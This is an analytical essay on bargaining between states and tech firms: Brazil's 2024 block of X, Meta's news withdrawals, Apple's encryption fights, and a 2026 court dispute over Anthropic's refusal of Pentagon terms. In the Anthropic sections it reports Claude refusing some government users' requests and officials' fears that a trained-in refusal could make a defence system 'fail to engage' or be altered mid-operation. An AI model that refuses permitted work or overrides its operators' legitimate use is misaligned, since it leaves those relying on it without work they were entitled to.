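# How far past disputes with online platforms predict disputes between states and AI developers

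## Bargaining power in disputes between governments and platforms

For about two decades, governments have ordered social networks, messaging services, search engines and device makers to take down posts, hand over data, pay local publishers or weaken encryption. The companies mostly comply. When they refuse, the dispute tends to be public and leaves a record of threats, fines, blocked services and concessions. A platform precedent is an earlier dispute of this kind that people use to try to predict a later one. Officials, lawyers and journalists now use platform precedents to guess how a state would fare against a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

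Frontier developers, like the big platforms, are mostly American or Chinese firms with customers in many countries and staff in few. But a developer depends on scarce chips and very large data centres, often reaches its customers through other firms, and keeps much of its value in model weights, which someone could copy. Customers can sometimes switch to models that anyone may download, and some governments have built a developer's models into their own security work. Some of these differences ought to strengthen the state's bargaining position and others the company's, and the effect of a few is hard to judge without looking at cases.

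### The usual course of a dispute

A dispute begins with a legal demand from a court, a regulator or a ministry. The company refuses, appeals or doesn't answer. Fines then accumulate, often by the day. If the company has local staff, the state may threaten them personally. Michigan Public's *Musk's X to be reinstated in Brazil* (2024), an Associated Press report, describes how India threatened in 2021 to arrest employees of Twitter, Facebook and WhatsApp over posts about farmers' protests. The state then throttles the service, which means slowing its traffic until people give up on it, or blocks it outright. Russia's regulator throttled the messaging service Telegram in February 2026. Eventually the company complies or leaves.

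Few disputes go through every step. Brazil's Supreme Court suspended Telegram in 2022 because the company had no legal representative in the country, and Telegram came back once it named one, according to Congresso em Foco's *1ª Turma do STF decide nesta segunda se mantém ou derruba suspensão*. Regulators have since suspended chatbots in a similar way. The dispute between Brazil and X (formerly Twitter) is the most useful example because it went through nearly all the steps in about two months and the judge in charge wrote down the sequence.

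### X in Brazil, August to October 2024

The case grew out of a police inquiry. According to a decision of the Supremo Tribunal Federal, Brazil's supreme court, which X posted in English, two online profiles had announced a project to expose federal police officers, and the suspected crimes were incitement and obstruction of an investigation into a criminal organisation. On 7 August 2024 Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered X to block nine people's accounts within two hours or face a fine of R$50,000 a day. Google and Meta also received blocking orders and complied on time, as Moraes (2024) noted in his written vote on the case.

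X did not comply. A court officer spent some days looking for someone who would accept the papers, because the representative on file had left and the new one, Rachel de Oliveira Villa Nova Conceição, did not reply to an email. On 16 August Moraes gave the company's lawyers 24 hours to comply. If X still refused, he would fine Conceição R$20,000 a day, remove her from her post and order her arrest. The next day X announced that it was closing its Brazilian operations to protect its staff, and that the service would stay available to people in Brazil.

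Once X had no office or representative in Brazil, the courts had nobody there to summon, fine or arrest, while X's users noticed no change. Moraes treated this as an admission that X meant to go on disobeying. He argued that Brazilian law requires a foreign company to keep a representative who can receive a summons, so that it cannot do business in the country beyond the reach of its courts, and that the 2014 internet law lets a judge suspend a service that disobeys. He gave X 24 hours to name someone. The court's clerks recorded no answer by 8:08 p.m. on 29 August, and on 30 August he ordered X blocked, remarking that the fines and summonses so far had been "totally useless".

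The telecoms regulator had to enforce the block until X obeyed the outstanding orders, paid its fines and named a representative. Zanin (2024), another justice on the case, restated these conditions in his own opinion. Moraes also set a fine of R$50,000 a day for any person or firm that got round the block, for instance with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises where a user is. JURIST's *Brazil Supreme Federal Court upholds nationwide suspension of X* (2024) reports that a panel of five justices upheld the decision, though Justice Luiz Fux had a reservation about penalising people who were not party to the case. The bar association objected to the VPN fine as well. *Nota publica sobre decisao do STF sobre VPNs* (2024), by the digital-rights group Data Privacy Brasil, also objects to the fine but judges the suspension of X itself proportionate, which suggests that the court had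 support even among its critics.

In mid-September an update to X's app restored access for Brazilian users, and the court imposed a fine of R$5 million a day (JURIST, *X must pay fines to resume activities in Brazil*, 2024). X reappointed Conceição on 20 September and blocked the nine accounts, then paid its fines into the wrong bank account (Global Voices, *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts suspension of X after Musk backs down*, 2024). Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, after X had met all his demands. The suspension had lasted 39 days and X's fines totalled R$28.6 million, according to PPC Land's *Brazil's Supreme Court lifts 39-day ban on X* (2024).

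The fines X faced in Brazil came to roughly US$5 million, about a hundredth of one per cent of the $44 billion that its owner, Elon Musk, had paid for the company. Losing the Brazilian market may have mattered more. It was X's third-largest, according to an Emarketer analyst quoted by Michigan Public, who attributed X's reversal to the loss of millions of users and the advertising revenue they brought. X gave the reporters no comment, so this is an outsider's inference. The timing fits either explanation, because X yielded after three weeks without most of its Brazilian users but also within days of receiving a daily fine a hundred times larger than the original one. However, penalties alone had not made X comply in August.

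The block also hurt Brazilian users. CBS News put X's audience at about 40 million people a month, roughly a fifth of the population, and found that many had moved to its rivals Threads and Bluesky, though neither came close to X's reach. Neither the disruption to users nor protests by thousands of people in São Paulo changed the court's position.

People remember the precedents in which someone refused, but X's defiance should not be read as typical, even of X. Brazil's prosecutor-general, in an opinion that Moraes reproduced, cited a press report that Musk had obeyed hundreds of removal orders from India and Turkey without complaint.

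### Meta's news withdrawals and Apple's encryption disputes

In February 2021 Australia's parliament was about to pass a code that would let the government push large platforms into arbitration over payments to news publishers. Facebook (now Meta) responded by removing news from its Australian service, which also blanked the pages of health departments and emergency services. Within a week the government agreed to amend the bill so that the treasurer would have to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the code to it. Facebook restored news and signed deals, which Meta announced in 2024 it would not renew. Canada passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in June 2023. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there that August and still had not restored it two years later, while Google settled for payments of C$100 million a year. The Canadian law applied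 only to platforms that carry news, so Meta complied with it by dropping news. Meta kept its users, and the government had no obvious next step.

Apple's disputes concern what the company will build. In February 2016, a US magistrate judge ordered it to write software that would let the FBI guess an iPhone's passcode without the phone erasing itself. One of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, had used it as a work phone, and his employer, the county, owned it and agreed to the search. Apple refused, arguing that a tool made for one phone would soon be used on others. The government dropped the case in March after an outside party unlocked the phone, so no higher court ruled on the question. In early 2025, the press reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, including those of users outside Britain.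 Instead of building the access, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers and challenged the order before a tribunal. In August, the US director of national intelligence announced that Britain had dropped the demand, but by October the press was reporting a new order limited to British users.

### Four predictions

Taken together, these disputes suggest four things about how a fight between a state and an AI developer would go.

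1. The state acts inside its own territory. Brazil could cut off X's Brazilian traffic and threaten its Brazilian representative, and it could do nothing to X's service in Mexico. When Britain reportedly reached for the backups of foreigners, it ran into the objections of the United States.
2. The state's main weapon is the loss of users and revenue. X sat through fines and threats, and yielded during a block.
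3. Users' attachment to the service protects the company, because a government that takes away something popular has to answer for it. The support here is mixed. Australia softened its bill within days of losing news on Facebook, and Russia's first ban on Telegram, from 2018 to 2020, hardly reduced its availability, partly because the company and its users worked to get round it. Brazil's court cut off millions of people and held firm.
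4. The company can leave the market with its product intact. X without Brazil was a smaller X, and Facebook without Canadian news was almost the same Facebook.

All four are drawn from public refusals by very large companies, so they provide little evidence about the many demands that companies meet quietly. They also leave out why one side gives way, which some bargaining theory helps explain.

### Leverage and the equal split

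An outside option is what a party gets if the two sides reach no agreement. In Brazil's dispute with X, Brazil's outside option was a country where people used Bluesky and Threads instead, and X's was to operate in the rest of the world. A party's leverage depends on how much ending the relationship would hurt the other side compared with how much it would hurt the party itself. A state has less leverage over a company if ruining the company would also ruin the state's own hospitals.

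The economist Abhinay Muthoo illustrates bargaining with a house sale in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000). Aruna will sell for anything above £50,000 and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. A sale therefore creates £20,000 of benefit, called the surplus, and the price determines how they split it. If both are equally keen to settle, they will probably agree on £60,000, which gives each of them half.

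The same reasoning, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash in 1950, gives a rule for any two parties whose gains one can add up and divide freely: each side gets its outside option plus half of the surplus. Write V for the value of the relationship to both sides together, S for the state's outside option and C for the company's. The surplus is V − S − C, and the state's share is

S + (V − S − C)/2 = (V + S − C)/2.

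Only the gap between the two outside options affects how V, the value of the relationship, is divided. In an invented example, the relationship is worth 100, the state's outside option is worth 40 and the company's is worth 20. The surplus is 40, and splitting it equally gives the state 60 and the company 40.

| | State's outside option | Company's outside option | Surplus | State gets | Company gets |
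|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| State finds a better substitute | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| State makes a breakdown worse for the company | 40 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 30 |

A state can improve its own alternative, say by helping a domestic rival to grow, or worsen the company's, as Brazil did when it took part of X's fines from the frozen accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite-internet firm (JURIST, *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts*, 2024). With these numbers, both routes lead to a 70-30 split. If the talks fail, however, each side loses 10 when the state has the better substitute and 30 when the company's option is zero, in which case more than half of the relationship's value disappears.

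The rule also shows how leverage changes the terms. Suppose the state and the company start on terms of 50 each, with outside options of 40 and 20. Ending the relationship would cost the state 10 and the company 30, so the state can credibly ask for more. It can keep doing so until the terms reach 60 and 40, where each would lose 20 by walking away. The gains from the relationship are then split equally, and neither side has leverage left to use.

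### When the rule fails

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, called it naive to use outside options directly as the disagreement payoffs in Nash's solution. They proposed instead that an outside option affects the deal only if the party would actually take it, and their experiment favoured that prediction over the conventional one. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives the reasoning, using a model in which two players take turns making offers and both lose something from delay. If they are equally patient and the offers come quickly, each can expect about half of the total by continuing to bargain, so neither can credibly threaten to leave for an alternative worth less than that.

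Applying this to the invented numbers changes the results. Options of 40 and 20 are both below 50, so each side gets 50. Cutting the company's option to zero doesn't change the deal, but raising the state's option to 60 gets the state exactly 60, because the company only has to match what the state could get elsewhere.

Which version suits a dispute between a state and a company depends on how the relationship might end. Muthoo considers talks that could collapse through some event that neither side controls. In his example, the housing market may pick up before Aruna and Mohan agree, in which case each would deal with someone else, for a profit of £3,000 to her and £7,000 to him. That leaves only £10,000 of the original £20,000 to divide between them, and an even split puts the price at £58,000. This is the equal-split rule with the breakdown payoffs in place of S and C. Binmore, Rubinstein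 and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, proved that offer-and-counter-offer bargaining under a risk of breakdown approaches Nash's solution as that risk becomes negligible. Elections, leaks, court rulings and new competitors can all end a negotiation between a government and a technology company, so the equal split is probably the better first guess. The objection is still useful where only a deliberate decision can end the relationship, because a mediocre alternative then matters only if someone would actually take it.

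Both versions take the outside options as given, but in a real dispute each side has to persuade the other that it would carry out its threat. Binmore and colleagues, in their account of turn-taking offers, call a threat that an offer is final "mere bombast" unless the threatener would be better off going through with it. Carrying out a threat also harms the side that made it, and the harm can grow every day. Muthoo gives examples of preparing for this from labour disputes, such as a union building up a strike fund and Margaret Thatcher's government stocking a year's worth of coal before it took on the miners. He also describes negotiators making public promises so that retreat becomes embarrassing, which ought to win them better terms. Musk denounced Moraes for weeks and then accepted all of his terms, so the embarrassment evidently hurt X less than losing the market did.

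Courts don't fit bargaining theory well. A judge who has found a breach of the law does not settle for partial compliance, and Moraes' terms hardly changed between August and October. Courts can also weaken a government's position, since a ruling against it removes a threat that officials had counted on. Reputation matters because the parties will deal with each other again and others are watching. Apple's fight over a single phone makes little sense if only that phone was at stake, and if Brazil's supreme court had let X return without a representative, it would have had trouble demanding one from any other company. Finally, neither side knows how much the other can bear. Muthoo points out that strikes and wars are partly a damaging way to find out, which probably explains some of X's 39 days offline in Brazil.

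### How a model is made and served

To apply this to an AI developer, one has to know what can be seized, cut off or withheld. Building a frontier model requires specialised chips that perform enormous numbers of multiplications at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Operators install tens of thousands of them in a data centre, a building with its own high-capacity power supply, cooling and very fast connections between the chips. Some developers own their data centres, and many rent space from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

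To train a model, a program feeds it a vast quantity of text. The model predicts each next fragment, and the program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. This runs for weeks or months, and further rounds of training then shape how the model behaves towards users. The result is a set of hundreds of billions of numbers or more, called the model weights. Producing them takes an industrial plant, but they fit on a portable drive or two. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model without the developer's help.

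Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. Chips use the model's weights to compute the answer to a user's question one fragment at a time, so a developer with many customers needs many chips long after training has ended. A social network needs servers too, but showing someone a page of posts takes far less computation than generating a page of text.

Most customers have hosted access, which means they send questions to a model whose weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. The developer's position resembles X's in Brazil, in that it can serve a country from abroad and close an account whenever it chooses, while the government can order the country's networks to block the traffic. Some developers instead publish their weights as open-weight models, which anyone may download and run.

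A customer with secrets to keep may want a copy of the model's weights that runs inside its own system, such as a classified military network with no internet connection. Social networks had little reason to offer such an arrangement. The developer may never see the questions users ask, and it may have no technical means of switching the copy off. It can refuse to supply the next version or repair the current one, but the installed model keeps working.

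## When a government relies on a model for security work

Brazil's supreme court could hear cases without X, so it could block the platform without interrupting its own work. Armies and intelligence agencies do use AI models in their operations, which suggests that a frontier developer should be able to bargain harder than a platform. According to this argument, once a government builds a model into its security work, replacing it is slow and costly because officials have arranged software, staff training and security approvals around it. The government would therefore lose more from ending the relationship than a developer with many other customers would, so the developer can insist on its terms.

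Each step is open to doubt. A model that agencies use every day may have a rival that does the job nearly as well. Slow replacement does little harm if the old model keeps running in the meantime. The government also makes regulations and brings prosecutions, so it can punish a supplier in ways that an ordinary buyer can't. The best test so far is the dispute between Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department used Claude in military operations, the company refused the department's terms, and the relationship ended.

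### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The two sides agreed on most of the history she set out. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. A defence security agency gave Anthropic Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government, arranged to supply Claude Gov to all three branches. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according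 to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

The government could easily become dependent on Claude because a rival starting from nothing would have faced a similar wait for clearance, and defence contractors had meanwhile built Claude into their own products.

Anthropic restricts its models partly through training, which makes Claude decline some requests, and partly through a usage policy that customers accept. The policy for the department was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the model would choose a target and launch the strike. Both prohibitions were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on Claude Gov and could not see what the department did with it.

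In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions without a person in charge. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law did not satisfy him.

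Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which a company trying to exploit its customer's dependence would not do. Anthropic insisted on its terms, but it never threatened to withdraw Claude, and the department already knew it could leave amicably.

The department had reasons to think the dispute was about more than contract language. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had ordered on 9 January that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause, so an exception for Anthropic would have undercut a general rule. Then an Anthropic executive asked a defence software vendor about Claude's role in an overseas operation. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use, but officials took the question as a warning of what might happen in the next operation.

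### The ultimatum and the designations

On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold "any veto power" over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and the department's partners. The designation bars a supplier from certain defence procurement because the supplier could endanger national security systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without its restrictions.

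In terms of the equal-split rule, the designation would lower Anthropic's outside option, since the company would lose other business along with the contract. The Defense Production Act would instead have taken away Anthropic's freedom to refuse a deal.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that relied on it, such as the Department of War, had six months to phase it out. Trump also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company.

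Hegseth then made formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March. Both let officials exclude a supplier from sensitive information technology, but only after finding in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The statutes differ in whom they cover, and that difference later decided much of the litigation. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until about the end of August, to remove Anthropic's products.

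| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems protected | The department's national security systems | Information technology of federal agencies generally |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
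| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Negotiations were still under way on the morning of 4 March, the day after the determinations, when Michael sent Amodei contract language with the remark "I think we are very close here". Someone in the department evidently still thought a deal was worth having.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

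Hegseth never carried out his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its central power lets the president require a company to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them ahead of other orders. The Pentagon routinely uses this power to get its orders filled first, and in March 2020 Trump invoked it to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

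Under the Act, the government could probably have made Anthropic keep selling the department a model it already sold, and serve the department first if computing capacity ran short. It is less clear whether the government could have removed the two prohibitions. The Commerce Department's rules allow a company to reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was an established term, because the department had bought Claude under it from the beginning. The government could have answered that terms of sale cover matters such as payment and delivery, and that a supplier cannot decide how the armed forces use what they buy. No court has settled the question.

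An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend. When a model declines a task because of its training, it will still decline after a clause is deleted from the contract, so someone has to produce a different model. Congress wrote the Act to obtain goods and services that companies can provide, and Anthropic did not offer a Claude trained to accept those tasks. Apple took a similar position in its dispute with the FBI, but the government relied on a different law then and no higher court ruled, so the precedent shows only how the argument would begin. Anthropic could also have objected that choosing what to train into a model is a form of expression.

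The Act also gives the government no obvious way to take the model. Congress let the original powers to requisition property lapse in 1953, and none of the remaining provisions plainly covers an order to hand over model weights. Even with the weights, the department would have depended on the company's engineers, whose best work is difficult to compel.

Making both threats at one meeting looked inconsistent, because the Act treats a supplier as essential to national defence and the designation treats it as a danger. Lin later cited the inconsistency as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a country can need a supplier it distrusts, and the need makes the distrust more serious. Making both threats did weaken Hegseth's bargaining position a little, because threatening to compel delivery meant admitting that the product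 was hard to replace.

### Judge Lin's ruling on retaliation

Anthropic filed in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Judge Lin, who heard the rest of the case, suspended the measures before her on 26 March but left the department free to change suppliers by ordinary means. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

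By then the government's case had narrowed. In a four-page memorandum of 2 March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during combat, and that a hostile company could leave hidden ways into the system. Anthropic produced evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not reach a copy of Claude once the department had deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings outsiders cannot read. Its remaining objection was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, and Michael attributed this partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

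Lin read that phrase as a sign of unconstitutional retaliation. The First Amendment forbids officials to punish someone for protected speech. Under the test she applied, a plaintiff must show that the speech was protected, that the punishment was severe enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government must then prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech. The department's lawyers argued that it would have, since a silent refusal of the contract term would have presented the same risk.

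Lin gave several reasons for disbelieving this. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department had given the company clearances and praised its product. Nobody in the record called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the disagreement became public. The government's lawyers also said Anthropic could have secretly altered Claude whatever the contract allowed. If that is true, signing on 27 February would not have removed the risk, so the refusal to sign cannot fully explain the designation.

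Her argument from timing is weaker than the rest. The measures came a day after Amodei's public statement, but also on the day Hegseth's deadline for accepting the terms expired, so the timing is equally consistent with a penalty for refusing the terms or for speaking publicly. Michael's memorandum is better evidence because it gives the company's conduct in the press as a reason.

She also rejected the government's claim that it had the latitude an employer or customer has over the speech of its staff and contractors. She reasoned that a customer can end a contract, but that an order to every agency and every military contractor is an exercise of sovereign power. This distinction between a government's leverage as a buyer and its leverage as a state matters beyond the case.

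Lin held that section 3252 covers adversaries who sabotage or subvert a system, not a company that openly insists on limits in a contract. Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that nothing in the record described the milder measures he was supposed to have considered. The company, Lin concluded, should have had a hearing before the penalty. Anthropic lost its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

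### The government's case and the D.C. Circuit

The government's position is stronger than the "trust" argument that Lin rejected, and it does not depend on Anthropic being hostile. Officers who plan an operation around software have to know that it will do what they ask. If the supplier has built its own judgement into the software, the officers are also relying on that judgement, when nobody has time to argue with it. A defensive system that doesn't fire because of its supplier's judgement leaves people as exposed as one that an enemy has sabotaged.

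A restriction trained into a model is worse for a customer than one written in a contract, because the customer cannot read in advance what the model will refuse. Testing finds only the refusals that testers think to provoke. The scope of the two prohibitions was also unclear, since people disagree about how much human involvement makes a weapon no longer autonomous. Michael said in a declaration that in December Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to phone for permission if it needed an exception during an operation. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy, but an offer of exceptions on request would still have alarmed a military planner.

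There is also a democratic argument. Congress, the courts and an elected president decide what the American military may do, and voters can remove some of them, whereas nobody elected Amodei. If he thinks surveillance law has fallen behind the technology, he should make that case to Congress. Leaving these decisions to public institutions would also protect the public from a supplier whose own limits were much worse than Anthropic's. Finally, not renewing the contract would have left Claude in the products that other contractors sold to the department, so officials had some reason to want a measure that covered those products too.

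Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, accepted the core of this argument in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the neighbouring words, sabotage and malice, show that Congress meant hostile acts. According to passages of Anthropic's later petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" in a neutral sense, close to operating or controlling something, so that the law looks at the company's conduct and ignores its reasons. Training Claude to decline tasks therefore counted. Katsas did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" (quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With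 Anthropic*, 2026), but they were irrelevant under this reading.

The majority relied on occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests and on the dispute over the overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's conclusion that the department could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Katsas rejected the free-speech claim, holding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation. He also rejected the due-process claim, holding that prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough.

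Some of the factual support for this reasoning looks thin. The refusals Lin examined occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Lin had found that each update is a whole new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it. Those tests would catch a crude change but probably miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual situations.

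The breadth of the majority's reading is a more serious difficulty. Every developer trains its models to decline some requests, so under this reading every developer manipulates its product. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* reports that OpenAI, which took over Anthropic's business with the Pentagon, said it would limit autonomous killing and mass surveillance through its own usage constraints. The department could therefore designate OpenAI as well whenever it found those constraints inconvenient. The government can answer that Congress meant the secretary to choose which risks to act on, as it did in many security laws, but that leaves suppliers relying on little more than his goodwill.

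### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*. In her opinion, which MeriTalk quotes, she wrote that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition. This contradicts the passages quoted from her, most likely because the summary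 is missing a "not".

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, because one law covers adversaries and the other covers anyone, but they conflict directly on the motive. Lin found that officials punished Anthropic for what it said, while Katsas found that they excluded it for what it refused to sign. The government has appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which put the appeal on hold until the decision in Washington.

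On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same panel or all its judges. It mainly argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor. It also argued that the secretary had bypassed the law's notice requirements and that the majority had ignored plain evidence of retaliation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sided with Anthropic on the statute and criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats that worried it. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

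By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive. Those cases don't show how often the full court turned such petitions down, so the prediction deserves some caution.

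### How much the department needed Claude

The best evidence of dependence is how long the department took to stop using Claude. Hegseth had determined that an "urgent national security interest" required immediate action, yet he required Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months. Claude stayed in Maven, the military's system for sifting intelligence and identifying possible targets, until about the end of September. The department had stopped using Claude by 5 October, a little over seven months after the president's order and about five weeks after its own deadline at the end of August.

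Seven months is slow for an organisation that considers a product dangerous. Lin's injunction may explain some of the delay, because it suspended one designation from late March, although the other stayed in force. But the department had strong reason to remove Claude from Maven before the D.C. Circuit ruled on whether continued use was a danger, which suggests that removal was not easy. It was probably hardest where the model was built deeply into other software. Contractors' trade associations told Lin that their members would have to re-engineer products they sold to the government.

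Elsewhere the change was quick. The Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week of the president's order, and the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked Claude the same day. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a rival model to serve a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Office staff who use a chatbot to draft and summarise can apparently change suppliers in days, at least if they don't have to check that the replacement is as good.

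The department also had other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also supplied models. Hegseth's remark about other vendors was therefore credible. The government could choose among several competing models of roughly similar ability, so it had better substitutes than Brazilians had for X.

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which brought in at most $100 million a year, and the company's revenue grew throughout the dispute. The designation put more revenue at risk because it could scare away customers who also did business with the military. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about it, and the company told Lin that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood. Her injunction in March limited that damage early, so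 revenue growth under the injunction is poor evidence of what the full set of measures would have done.

The dispute ended in a break that both sides could bear, contrary to what the argument from reliance predicts. One reason is that the department ran deployed copies of the model. In an invented example, the relationship is worth 100 and the company's outside option is 20. The government would get 40 if it lost the model overnight, but 70 once it had installed a replacement. The equal-split rule gives the government 60 in the first situation and 75 in the second. If officials can keep the old copy running until they have installed the new one, a break leaves the government much closer to 70 than to 40. With hosted access, the developer could close the account and leave the government without a model until the replacement was ready.

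The rule also predicts that the two sides will settle whenever there is something to gain, and Michael's email of 4 March suggests that there was. Perhaps they failed to settle because the issue was hard to divide. Anthropic had already traded away the restrictions it could do without, and it considered the remaining two essential to its purpose. The department considered any supplier's veto intolerable in principle. More money or a longer contract could not have resolved the disagreement, although careful drafting might have.

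Reliance also helped the government in court. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with how the department secures "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The importance of the technology became a reason for judges to leave the military's choices alone, though Anthropic might have expected it to lead the military to treat the company gently.

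### Mythos and the next model

The strongest evidence for the developer's leverage came after the break. On 7 April, less than six weeks after the president's order, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports cited in the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, were beginning to deploy it.

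Lin saw this as further proof that officials did not believe their own assessment of the risk. It also indicates that Anthropic's leverage came from Mythos. The department could keep running its copies of the existing Claude models while it moved to rivals, but only Anthropic could provide Mythos. That leverage lasts only as long as rivals have nothing similar, which may not be long, since several developers are competing at the same level and release new models often.

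There is no sign, however, that Mythos led the department to accept the terms Anthropic had refused to give up. The department did not withdraw the designation under section 4713, completed the phase-out and was still defending its position in November. Anthropic's relations with other parts of the government improved without any change in the two clauses. The company held out in the ordinary sense, since it never signed, but it did not get the department to keep buying on its conditions, as it should have if the argument were right.

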